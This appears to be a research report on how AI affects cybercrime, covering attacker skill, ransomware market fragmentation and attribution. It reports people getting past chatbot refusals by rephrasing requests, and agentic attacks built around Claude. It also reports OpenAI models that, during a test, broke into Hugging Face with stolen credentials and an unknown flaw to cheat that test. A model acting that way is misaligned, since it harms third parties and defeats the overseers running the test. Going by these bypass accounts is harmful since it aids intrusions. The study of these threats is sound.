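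The highest-scoring actor in these records, which also got the most out of autonomous AI, was skilled enough to build a complicated system around it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the group's espionage campaign, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model chain the stages of an attack together, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the operator as probably a Chinese state-sponsored group.

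### The people behind known attacks

Individual cases are useful because police and investigators sometimes establish what the attacker could do without AI. For example, *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, describes the case of a high school student from Osaka. Police allege that in January 2025 he used a program he had made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes. They believe he got ChatGPT to cooperate by not directly mentioning an attack. He admitted the charges.

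The teenager had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, so he was not the beginner that headlines about a teenager and a chatbot suggest. Police later arrested a second suspect, aged 18, who denies parts of the accusation. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, he had taught himself to program from about the third grade and had once come third in a cybersecurity competition. The program had circulated in a group chat, and the authorities believe that others may have joined in, including a boy then in the sixth grade. If he did, he may have been a real beginner, but he would have been using a tool that a skilled teenager had already finished. Beginners relied on tools made by skilled people long before ChatGPT.

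In a similar Japanese case, police arrested a 15-year-old in July 2026 over an attack that deleted 46,812 accounts on an anime streaming service. Hiru News quotes him as saying he wrote the source code himself, found it ran slowly, and asked ChatGPT to help him finish it in a different programming language. AI improved an attack he could already have carried out.

Three boys aged 14 to 16 may come closer to the popular idea of unskilled people using AI to commit serious cybercrime. They allegedly used ChatGPT to make a program that took out mobile phone contracts in other people's names. According to a 2025 report in the Jordan Times, they sold at least 2,500 contracts for around $50,000 in cryptocurrency. If they had little programming experience, AI may have been essential to the scheme. They also relied on more than 200,000 IDs and passwords bought from the older criminal market.

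The ransomware group FunkSec may be another example, though many of its attacks did little damage. CSIS notes that the group openly acknowledged using AI to develop some of its code. It also notes that two ransomware variants, FunkLocker and RALord, contain the same encryption flaws, which came from templates that WormGPT had generated. This shows that some people did build working malware with the criminal chatbots, contrary to the impression from the forums, but failed to notice the model's mistakes.

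The most serious case involving a lone attacker is probably the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and break into them faster. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got past the refusal and was carrying out a live attack within 40 minutes. CSIS describes the attacker as a capable person who directed every stage of the intrusion and achieved far more than would have been possible without AI. AI that lets one person do the work of several could let members of a gang set up on their own, but this case isn't evidence that a beginner could have carried out the same breach.

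These cases are not a representative sample of attackers. Police catch careless people more easily. The Osaka student, for example, announced his attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. If beginners are more careless than experts, they should be overrepresented among those arrested, which makes it more significant that so many of the people in these cases were skilled. But journalists and investigators pay most attention to attacks that do a lot of damage, so many small attacks by beginners could go unreported.

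### Attacks run by agents

In the cases so far, a person used AI while directing the attack. In the summer of 2026, companies began to report intrusions in which a model did much more of the directing.

The clearest demonstration came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, reported for the Associated Press that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get secret information that would help them cheat on the test. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one still in internal testing. No criminal was involved, and Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

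This shows that a model can supply the technical skill for an intrusion into a real company without a person directing it. It is uncertain whether a beginner could get a model that strong to attack a target of their choosing. The beginner would still face the restrictions that frustrated forum members, and would have to carry out all the parts of the crime that come after the break-in.

The security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack that came to light that same month as the first that a language model had run from start to finish (The Next Web, *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack*, 2026). Sysdig attributes the attack to an agent it calls JADEPUFFER, which broke in, stole credentials and wiped a working database. However, CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent did not accomplish every step.

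We can't judge the skill of the person who set up the agent from the fact that no human was at the keyboard. GTG-1002 also left most of the work to a model, and it was probably state-sponsored. But JADEPUFFER suggests how an attack could go wrong for a criminal who leaves too much to AI. The victim could never satisfy the ransom demand, so the attack did serious damage but couldn't work as extortion. An operator who wanted a reputation for returning victims' data would consider that a failure.

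Investigators know more about an attack in September 2026, which Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, describes in *3AM Hits European Schools*. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of a group of UK schools and used it to reach others. Baciu thinks that a person and a model shared the work, mostly because of the timing. When a command failed, the attacker tried a new version 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was one small detail or a complete rewrite. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite. But the attacker took several minutes to move on to a new task, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do next.

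The attacker also got some details of a common backup product wrong, as a model might if it didn't look them up. But Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it can't say which model was involved or whether a person was copying its answers over by hand. Apart from the ransomware, the attack relied on ordinary Windows features and a few publicly available tools.

The 3AM attacker was already working with a ransomware group, and seems to have chosen the steps and left the fiddly, repetitive work to the model. A less experienced affiliate might get stuck on exactly this sort of work. If a model can keep reading error messages and trying again until something works, beginners will be held back less by broken code they can't fix, one of their main complaints on the forums. In that respect, the attack is more worrying than it would seem from the affiliate's background.

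There is still little evidence from the autumn. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Spain's data protection agency was still investigating the breach in September.

### Why the evidence conflicts

The sources disagree partly because they look at different people. Open forums attract hobbyists, newcomers and small-time fraudsters. Anthropic's sample is people who used its models persistently enough to get banned. Investigators study attackers who did enough damage to attract attention. AI may do little for the typical forum member but help a small minority a great deal, and that minority shows up in the other two groups.

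The forum studies are much better at ruling out a widespread change than at detecting a few new serious attackers, who could still matter a lot. If AI turned one in every thousand of Dread's 50,761 users into a serious attacker, that would add about 51 attackers, and researchers could easily miss them among more than 370,000 posts and comments. Europol counted a little over 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, so 51 independent newcomers would be a substantial addition if each did about as much harm as an existing brand.

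The sources also measure different things. Forum posts show what people say about AI, ban records show what they ask it to do, and investigations show what happened to a victim. An enthusiastic beginner might join every forum discussion about AI, send Claude a long list of dangerous requests, and never break into anything. That person could correctly be classed as a failure in the forum data and as a risk by Anthropic.

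People disagree partly because they have different kinds of harm in mind. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts on online safety, covering child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The experts said AI makes harmful content easier to create, including sophisticated propaganda and deepfakes. Their judgement was about content, though, and a beginner can usually tell whether a picture looks convincing but will find it much harder to tell whether a program will work inside a stranger's network.

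AI has quickly reduced the skill needed to make fake sexual images. In 2023, Hughes and colleagues found a forum member selling AI-generated nude pictures of real women for a dollar each, which suggests that buyers couldn't easily make their own. In early 2026, people with no special skill made sexualised images of real people using the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. So AI has let unskilled people do serious harm, but there is little evidence so far that it has let them carry out major network intrusions.

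Some of the disagreement also arises because the evidence covers different periods. The Dread data end in January 2026, Anthropic's in March and the other forum data in July. The 3AM attack took place in September. An AI tool that couldn't help a beginner in 2024 may be able to in 2026, and a study that pools several years of posts will show this change late. The forum posts from the first half of 2026 are the best check available, and they show much wider use of AI but not much more success among novices.

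### Do mid-level groups gain the most?

According to CSIS, the security company CrowdStrike considers moderately resourced attackers, such as North Korea and the ransomware group Akira, "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. These attackers know enough to check and use what a model produces, but they used to lack the staff to work at great speed or scale. Beginners benefit less because they can't spot the model's errors. Leading states such as Russia and China also benefit less, because they already have skilled people and AI only refines what they can do.

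North Korean operatives get remote jobs at Western technology firms under false names. They use AI to alter their photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and help with the programming, which lets one person hold three or four jobs at once. AI increases how much work one person can take on, but the scheme still needs someone who can do at least some of that work and recognise a bad answer.

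Much of the other evidence supports the same conclusion. The forum members who gained most could already program, and the attackers in Osaka and Mexico had skills before they had AI. CSIS notes that Fancy Bear, a highly capable Russian group, built AI into its LAMEHUG malware without making the malware noticeably more effective. GTG-1002 is an exception. If it was a state-sponsored group, at least one well-resourced attacker gained a great deal from AI.

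CrowdStrike's claim is a judgement, however, and nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would require estimating what the same attackers could have done without AI, at several levels of skill. CrowdStrike also reports an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries between 2024 and 2025, but this number would rise even if existing groups adopted AI and kept attacking at the same rate. Anthropic's correlation of 0.28 is also inconclusive. If AI helped moderately skilled attackers much more than beginners or experts, skill and benefit could show almost no correlation despite a strong pattern. Average scores for each level of skill would be more informative.

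The word "mid-level" also needs care, because it can cover both large ransomware groups and individuals. Akira has attacked more than 250 organisations, which is a lot for a ransomware group, though it may look moderate beside the operations of a national intelligence service. The several years of leak-site records collected by Müller and Yannikos average about 85 posts per group. If groups like Akira benefit most, AI is strengthening some of the larger criminal organisations, which would tend to concentrate ransomware. The same claim about mid-level skill would point towards fragmentation if the main beneficiaries are individuals like the Mexican attacker.

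The advantage of mid-level attackers may not last, because it depends on models making mistakes that beginners can't catch. The 3AM attack suggests models are getting better at finding and fixing their own errors. Guru and colleagues expect that the software built around a model will increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. This software takes skill to build, but its builder could rent it to others, as criminals already do with phishing kits and ransomware. That would come close to the Stand-Alone Complex. But on the forums that Hughes and colleagues followed until July 2026, the agents people discussed mostly did routine administration and ran fake accounts.

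## Has the ransomware market fragmented, and is AI the cause?

Security companies have counted ransomware groups every quarter for years, and their counts are the best available record for checking whether attackers are fragmenting. In the third quarter of 2026 they counted more active groups than ever before, and for the first time the ten largest claimed fewer than half of the victims. Six months earlier, the ten largest at that time had claimed 71%. AI may have contributed to the latest change, but so may police action, leaked code, quarrels over money and falling ransom payments.

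### A share that swings

The table below combines figures from Check Point's quarterly reports. The latest quarter's figures come from press coverage in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026).

| Quarter | Active groups | Victims on leak sites | Top-10 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 51 | 977 | 68% |
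| Q3 2024 | – | 1,270 | – |
| Q1 2025 | – | 2,285 | 71% |
| Q2 2025 | – | 1,607 | 63% |
| Q3 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 56% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 2,416 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 93 | 2,139 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% |

The count of 93 groups for the second quarter of 2026 comes from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). The company's November report gives a count of 91 for the same quarter.

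In Check Point Research's figures, the top ten groups' share of victims was higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so the whole fall took place over the next two quarters. Yet in May 2026 the firm described the period from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 as one of "steady fragmentation". Cl0p had inflated the early 2025 share by listing about 390 victims of a single campaign. But without Cl0p, the other nine groups still had about 65% of the remaining victims, and adding a new tenth group would bring the share close to its 2024 level.

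*Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) links the drop in the second quarter of 2026 to the end of Cl0p's campaign against users of Oracle's business software. But that campaign was too small to explain the drop. Cl0p had only 127 of the 2,122 victims in the first quarter, and removing them leaves the top-10 share at 69% or more.

The top-10 share changes less when comparing the same quarter in different years. It was 71% in the first quarter of both 2025 and 2026. It fell from 63% to 58% between the two second quarters, and from 56% to 49% between the two third quarters. This suggests a modest trend towards fragmentation alongside much larger swings, although two years of data are limited evidence.

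The two largest groups also kept their share of victims during the 2026 drop, with about 25% in both the first and third quarters. The share of the groups ranked third to tenth fell from roughly 46% to 24%. As a result, the effective number of groups rose from about 16 to about 25. Both figures are upper estimates, because groups without a published total were assumed to be equal in size.

The ten largest groups listed about 1,510 victims in the first quarter and 1,390 in the third, while the total for all other groups rose from about 610 to 1,440. Some of this growth does not reflect sustained new activity. According to Pogorelec, a group called Orova appeared in July, listed 35 victims in August and listed two in September. Another, DeadLock, published most of its victims in one batch, apparently from old attacks. Of the 117 brands, 42 had never listed a victim before, while about 25 of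 the previous quarter's brands listed no victims.

### Why trackers disagree

Black Kite's count of active groups rose from 61 in 2023 to 79 in 2024, 96 in 2025, 127 in March 2026 and 146 in June. Check Point counted just over 90 in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from how "active" is defined. Black Kite includes any group that has announced a victim in the previous 12 months, so a group that stopped operating in August 2025 still counted in June 2026.

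Counting groups over a long window also makes faster turnover look like growth. Suppose five groups start every month and each lasts ten months. At any moment 50 are operating, but 65 operate at some point in a quarter and 110 at some point in a year. If instead ten start every month and each lasts five months, there are still 50 at any moment, but the quarterly count rises to 80 and the yearly count to 170.

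Ransomware groups seem to be shutting down sooner. Black Kite found a median lifespan of 4.9 months for groups that first appeared between April and September 2025, compared with 12.8 months for those that appeared in the same months of 2024. It tracked both sets for the same length of time, so the comparison is fair. Turnover therefore accounts for some of the rise in Black Kite's group count and a smaller part of the rise in Check Point's.

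Trackers disagree even when they cover the same period. GuidePoint, another security company, counted 77 groups in the third quarter of 2025, while Check Point counted 85, according to ITPro's *The number of ransomware groups rockets as new, smaller players emerge*. TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025* reports that Emsisoft found 126 groups for the whole of 2025 in one public tracker and 141 in another. Victim totals vary less. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 victims in the quarter for which Check Point counted 2,830.

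The trend in the number of groups is more reliable than the count itself. GuidePoint counted 57% more groups in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before. The firm ReliaQuest saw the number of groups fall in the fourth quarter while victims rose by 50%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*. So the swing back towards concentration that winter was not a quirk of Check Point's method.

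A few groups also remain responsible for a large share of incident response firms' cases. Arete (2026) attributes more than a third of its ransomware and extortion cases in the first half of 2026 to Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom.

### The rise of The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen, one of the two largest groups in the third quarter of 2026, was barely a year old. Its founder calls himself Hastalamuerte and, more recently, Zeta88. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reviewed his forum posts from 2019 and 2020 and found that he was then a low-skilled hacker trying to learn the trade. In June 2020 he joined a several-month training course, and struggled with common tools for breaking into networks. By 2025 he had worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa, and his crew, ArmCorp, was a busy affiliate of Qilin.

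On 22 July 2025, a Qilin affiliate publicly accused the group of cheating him, in a post on the criminal forum RAMP. The security company Group-IB has reconstructed the dispute. He had demanded $500,000 from one victim. Qilin's staff told him that a firm acting for the victim had offered $60,000, and they agreed with him that $200,000 would be acceptable. Then the chat with the firm disappeared. He wanted $48,000 in compensation, which is 80% of the $60,000 offer, an affiliate's usual share.

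Group-IB thinks he had already decided to leave. A sample of The Gentlemen's ransomware reached VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, five days before the complaint and already contained the address of the new leak site. The lost deal could still have been his motive. He said he had waited 20 days to complain because he was busy writing his own software so that chats wouldn't get lost in future. If so, the deal collapsed about two weeks before the sample appeared. Group-IB counters that software of that quality takes weeks or months to develop.

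Unusually, The Gentlemen began with a stock of about 14,700 Fortinet firewalls that the group had already broken into, mostly through a flaw that let an attacker take control of the device without a password. The founder listed the devices on a web page where affiliates could choose their targets. He also had 969 working logins that the group had guessed. Check Point Research infers that most of this stock existed before the launch, because the group listed 38 victims within weeks. The stock also seems to have determined where the group attacked. In early 2026, 10.8% of its victims were in Thailand, which had many of the devices, and only 13.3% were in the United States, compared with about half of ransomware victims in general.

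The founder also offered affiliates 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 80%. The group listed 40 victims in the last quarter of 2025, 166 in the first quarter of 2026, and 339 in the third, when only Qilin listed more (366).

In May 2026 someone offered The Gentlemen's internal data for sale at $10,000, and some of the group's chats became public. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) identified nine accounts at the core of the operation. Zeta88 wrote the ransomware, ran the servers, chose targets for teams of two or three people, and paid the teams. He also carried out some attacks.

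The chats show how a successful group used AI. Zeta88 said he had built the group's control panel in three days with AI, but warned that the user still has to understand and correct the code. He preferred Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and told members to look up technical details with AI instead of asking in the chat. Members also discussed having an uncensored model sort through stolen files. Check Point believes this remained an idea, and the member who raised it admitted he didn't know how to do it. However, Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis* records that the group rented a graphics processor for data analysis in April 2026, so the plan may have gone further. KrebsOnSecurity reports findings from the threat research group PRODAFT that the founder also used AI to maintain the ransomware and to help after a break-in.

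AI may have saved Zeta88 weeks of programming, but it doesn't explain the firewalls, the generous split or the five years he spent learning the business. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), the group's members also studied the leaked chats of Black Basta, an older ransomware group, as a guide to phishing and reusing stolen passwords.

### Nine people and an eighth of the victims

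Only nine people run The Gentlemen, but it does harm on a large scale, accounting for 12% of listed victims in the third quarter of 2026. If AI helps more groups of nine reach a similar share, the market could become more concentrated while the average gang has fewer people.

Yet the creation of The Gentlemen also spread the harm across more groups, because its founder and crew had been working for Qilin, the market leader. If they had stayed and Qilin had claimed both groups' victims, Qilin would have had 25% of the market, and the effective number of groups would have been about 14 instead of 25. This exaggerates the effect, since some of The Gentlemen's affiliates came from elsewhere and Qilin might not have reached all the same victims. But it shows how much one large defection can matter compared with many tiny newcomers.

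Affiliates are a separate level of the market. Check Point obtained ransomware samples from 29 of the group's campaigns, each containing a contact ID for the affiliate responsible. It found eight IDs, one of them the founder's, and two of the eight accounted for 17 of the campaigns. The effective number of affiliates in the sample is less than five. The group almost certainly has other affiliates, since it had listed 412 victims by then, and several people often share the work and the ransom in one attack. Lagonsin describes a larger network of affiliates who do most of the breaking in. Still, the sample suggests that a few affiliates could be responsible for a large share of the attacks under a big brand.

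### Police action, leaked code, quarrels and money

The closure of large groups explains the fragmentation of 2025 fairly well without AI. RansomHub, the largest group until then, disappeared that spring, and 8Base, BianLian and Cactus also shut down or went quiet. Check Point Research argues that police operations hit the platforms and their administrators but leave affiliates free to join a rival or start their own leak site. In the third quarter of 2025, 47 of the 85 groups listed fewer than ten victims. Qilin recruited many of RansomHub's former affiliates, and by early 2026 the largest groups had regained their share.

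Closures explain the fragmentation in 2026 less well. Qilin, The Gentlemen, Akira, INC Ransom and DragonForce stayed in the top ten for all of the first three quarters. LockBit and Cl0p faded, and a smaller group called Sinobi stopped posting in April, but those three had listed only 370 victims between them in the first quarter, while groups outside the top ten listed about 830 more victims in the third quarter than in the first. The arrests of suspected members of the extortion groups ShinyHunters and KillSec came at the end of the third quarter, too late to have caused this growth.

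Newcomers can start more easily by using leaked code or reverse-engineering rivals' ransomware. Group-IB saw The Gentlemen reverse-engineer samples from Babuk, Qilin, LockBit and Medusa. But code from earlier leaks had been circulating for years, so it helps explain how newcomers could operate in 2026 more than why so many arrived at once.

White-label ransomware, a more recent development, lets a customer run its own brand on a supplier's infrastructure. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* says that services such as DragonForce's RansomBay have probably increased the number of new groups. If so, the brands are multiplying while their suppliers may be getting bigger. In early 2026, however, DragonForce's network was smaller than advertised. Check Point found that one supposed member, Obscura, had listed only about 20 victims in total, and that another, Devman,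 had already split off.

Quarrels over pay create new groups with experienced founders. The training organisation SANS reports that Hastalamuerte was one of several people who criticised Qilin on forums in the summer of 2025. VPN Central's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock* (2026) describes research by the firm Flare into criminals who claim experience with LockBit or Qilin and now promote rival platforms. Quarrels can also destroy a group. DLA Piper reports that VanHelsing collapsed after a developer ran off with its money and decryption keys.

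Ransoms have become harder to collect. The share of victims who pay has fallen for six years in a row, from 85% in 2019 to about 23% in mid-2026, according to Lagonsin. Even so, ransomware payments visible on blockchains exceeded $820 million in 2025. Davison reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the median payment rose by 167% to $400,000, while the average fell by 45% to just over $1 million. The average apparently fell because there were fewer enormous ransoms.

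In 2025, Check Point partly blamed fragmentation for the fall in payments, because victims have less reason to trust short-lived groups. In May 2026, it suggested that poor returns might drive out small operators and speed up consolidation, but the market then fragmented for two quarters running. The payment rate has also fallen every year, so it can't by itself explain why the top-10 share fell, recovered and fell again.

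Falling payment rates raise the victim counts on leak sites, because groups mostly list victims who refuse to pay. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 150 victims would refuse at the 2019 rate and 770 at the current rate. Part of the long rise in leak-site posts may therefore reflect more refusals rather than more attacks. Kaspersky's *State of ransomware in 2026* (2026) found that a smaller share of organisations had been affected by ransomware, even though leak sites listed more victims.

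If each attack brings in less, the standard model of market entry predicts fewer groups, unless starting a group has also become cheaper. The rising number of groups is therefore indirect evidence that startup costs have fallen. AI may be one reason, as may white-label services and cheap stolen logins.

### How to tell whether AI made the difference

Some security companies already treat AI as an established cause. When Black Kite announced its 2026 report, it said that AI is lowering the barrier to entry and the cost of ransomware operations. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) lists phishing, reconnaissance and extortion messages among the ways ransomware groups use AI. But established groups can use AI for all of these too, so widespread use doesn't show that AI increased the number of groups. DLA Piper's account of S-RM's cases describes noticeably more polished messages from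 established ransomware services, apparently because of language models.

The timing gives some support to the idea that AI is a cause. Hughes and colleagues saw many forum members start using Claude from January 2026, and the number of ransomware groups then rose from 71 to 117 in two quarters. No leading platform had closed to trigger the rise. But the count had already risen from 51 to 85 before the surge in AI coding, and beginners on the same forums still complained that Claude was little use to them.

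AI may also combine with the other causes. A quarrel or a police raid gives an affiliate a reason to leave a platform, and AI makes it easier to build a replacement than to join another group. In that case, the new founders would mostly be experienced criminals like Hastalamuerte, and beginners' complaints would be weak evidence of AI's effect on the number of groups.

One way to test this is to follow affiliates after comparable closures. If AI has made it easier to work independently, more affiliates should start their own groups after a recent closure than after an older one, and fewer should rejoin a large brand. Check Point's figures allow only a crude version of this test. Police disrupted LockBit in early 2024, and RansomHub closed in the spring of 2025. About a year after each event, the top-10 share was 71%. There was no visible difference between the two cases, but both events came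 before the 2026 boom in AI coding.

The founders' histories would also help. If AI is bringing new people into ransomware, many founders should have no record with older groups and share no flows of ransom money with them. If it mainly helps affiliates break away, investigators should find such connections. They could also check whether the time between a founder's first steps and the first victim is shorter for groups that rely heavily on AI than for groups that started in the same months without it. This comparison would be the most useful, because groups that start at the same time face the same police pressure, supply of leaked code and payment rates. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the 42 brands that first appeared in the third quarter of 2026 or for any earlier cohort.

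## Can attackers still be identified when there are many more of them?

Investigators can compare the histories of ransomware founders only if they know who the founders are. Attribution can mean anything from linking two incidents to naming a person or a government. It gets harder as attackers multiply, but not equally for all. Large groups that attack repeatedly remain fairly easy to recognise, while someone with no history who attacks once or twice can be very hard to find unless they make a mistake.

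### From a trace to a name

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty, which can stop anywhere between having no idea who the attacker is and naming them. They based their account largely on security companies' reports and interviews with analysts.

An investigation usually starts with traces in the victim's network. Some are single facts, such as an internet address, an email address or a domain name. Others are computed, such as a hash, a short signature of a file that stays the same unless the file changes. Analysts also record the intruder's behaviour, such as sending a certain style of email to junior staff and then logging in remotely to other machines.

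Next, analysts group incidents that seem to be the work of the same attacker. Attackers save effort by reusing servers and code, which leaves links between their operations. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that few people could have obtained. Shared code is much weaker evidence of a common attacker when it is easy to get. For example, the security company FireEye found suppliers, which it called "digital quartermasters", that gave the same software to several malicious groups.

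Working hours can also connect incidents. American prosecutors noted that a group of Chinese army hackers ran their control systems during business hours in Shanghai and turned them off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Such patterns are easy to fake, so analysts use them mainly to support other evidence.

Investigators usually need information from outside the victim's network to link a group to a person. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, used registration data to connect the nickname "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder named "office" contained pictures of military hats and a building in Shanghai that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Governments can draw on even more sources. When spies broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, the Pentagon's investigators used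 intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings to trace the intrusions to Russia.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to publish the findings. Officials often prefer silence because an accusation can expose their sources. But publishing the details makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve on it, and helps other organisations defend themselves. It can also disrupt the attackers. After the security company Mandiant exposed one Chinese army unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months. Two other spying operations disappeared after Kaspersky reported on them, even though its reports didn't name a suspected country.

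### Ten suspects or a thousand

A larger number of possible attackers weakens the same evidence. Suppose there are n equally likely candidates, and the traces are L times likelier if the true attacker left them than if any other candidate did. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the true attacker a probability of

L / (L + n − 1)

If L is 100 and there are 10 candidates, the probability is 100/109, or about 92%. With 1,000 candidates, it is 100/1,099, or about 9%. The traces are equally good in both cases, but a coincidental match is far more likely among 999 wrong candidates than among nine.

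Investigators can make up for this with more evidence. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises L to 10,000.

| Candidates | One clue | Two independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

So an investigator needs one more good clue to offset a hundredfold increase in candidates. This makes the drop from 92% to 9% less alarming than it looks, but independent clues can be scarce. For example, two affiliates of the same ransomware platform use the same software, negotiation portal and leak site, so matching all three identifies the platform but hardly helps to tell the affiliates apart.

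The candidates are also rarely equally likely. The number of ransomware groups in S-RM's cases rose from 58 to 67 in 2025, and DLA Piper writes that this has made attribution harder. But if all the groups were equally active, the extra nine would barely reduce the probability that a clue with an L of 100 identifies the right one, from 64% to 60%.

Fragmentation mostly makes the smaller groups harder to identify. Akira and Qilin accounted for almost half of S-RM's ransomware incidents. If each had 24% and the other 65 groups had 0.8% each, evidence with an L of 100 that pointed to Akira would be right about 97% of the time. The same evidence pointing to one of the small groups would be right only about 45% of the time.

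Small attackers can also hide behind the reputation of a large one. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a model in which a country that sees signs of a Russian attack becomes more willing to blame Russia for the next one. China or even France could then attack with less risk of being blamed. A small ransomware crew might benefit in the same way by imitating Akira.

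### Attackers without a past

A new attacker has no past incidents for analysts to compare with the current one. More than a third of the ransomware brands active in the third quarter of 2026 were new. Analysts therefore have to include "someone new" among the candidates, or they will tend to blame whichever known group looks most similar.

New groups may not have settled habits either. According to DLA Piper, many of the smaller groups in S-RM's cases were short-lived and badly coordinated. One of them, BlackCard, accidentally wiped its victim's servers while stealing data. Others set unrealistic deadlines or published stolen files too early. S-RM's difficulties probably come more from this disorder than from the increase from 58 groups to 67.

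Analysts can still try to link a newcomer's attacks to each other, but fragmentation makes this less reliable. If five groups carried out 20 attacks each, the 100 attacks would form 4,950 pairs, and 950 of those pairs would be the work of a single group. If 50 attackers carried out two attacks each, only 50 pairs would be the work of the same attacker. Suppose analysts find every true link but also wrongly connect 1% of the unrelated pairs. With five groups, they would make 40 false links alongside 950 true ones. With 50 attackers, they would make 49 false links alongside 50 true ones, so about half of the links they drew would be wrong.

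### How AI changes the clues

Programmers have habits in how they name things and structure their code, and software can learn to recognise these habits. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tested whether a model could disguise them by rewriting a program. The study checked whether a classifier trained to identify the programmers could still do so, and whether the rewritten programs still worked. Keeping the programs working was difficult, but the study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models at programming.

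When a model writes code from scratch, the code's style comes largely from the model. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tests whether a classifier can tell which of several models wrote a C program. The classifier was right 95.4% of the time with five models to choose from, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026). *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy among 20 models, and lists attributing malware to threat actors as future research.

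Identifying the model that wrote a piece of malware doesn't identify the person who used it. If a third of 1,000 suspects use DeepSeek, proof that DeepSeek wrote the malware still leaves more than 300. A classifier that is accurate among a few candidates can also fail among many. If the C classifier's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong models, its evidence had an L of about 83. A classifier of human programmers with the same L would pick the right one out of 1,000 less than 8% of the time.

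AI-written code can even create false links. FunkLocker and RALord share unusual flaws that came from WormGPT, and an analyst who didn't know the source might conclude that the same programmer wrote both.

Language clues are probably losing value faster. Rid and Buchanan describe how Kaspersky linked the Careto malware to Spanish speakers through the language settings of the programmers' computers and slang a foreigner would be unlikely to use. Faking such clues used to require a fluent speaker, but a chatbot can now write a ransom note in natural English or Spanish for anyone. S-RM saw a related change among affiliates based outside Russia and its neighbours, whose messages showed a better grasp of their victims' cultures.

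Working hours will also reveal less about attackers who leave an AI agent running overnight. But timing can show that an attacker used a model, as it did in the 3AM attack on British schools.

Widely shared tools also make attackers harder to identify. Guru and colleagues report that the espionage group GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and connected it to open-source tools. Anyone could assemble the same parts. The software that GTG-1002 built to coordinate them was more unusual and might be a better way to identify the group, but the ATT&CK catalogue has no entries yet for this sort of automation, so analysts who rely on the catalogue have no common way to record it.

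Many attackers also want help staying hidden. Of the 832 banned accounts in the study, 84.4% used Claude for techniques that evade a victim's defences, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or information. Most of this use was probably meant to avoid detection, but disguised code is also harder to match with older samples.

All this suggests several familiar clues are getting weaker, but none of these studies measured how often AI keeps investigators from identifying the attackers in real cases. Established groups still have leak sites, negotiation portals and cryptocurrency wallets, which AI doesn't make anonymous.

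### Mistakes, money and records

Attackers often give themselves away. Rid and Buchanan found that most of the convincing public evidence came from operators who made mistakes or didn't think about the traces they left. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post that gave an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on the anonymity network Tor before joining a chat that the FBI was watching.

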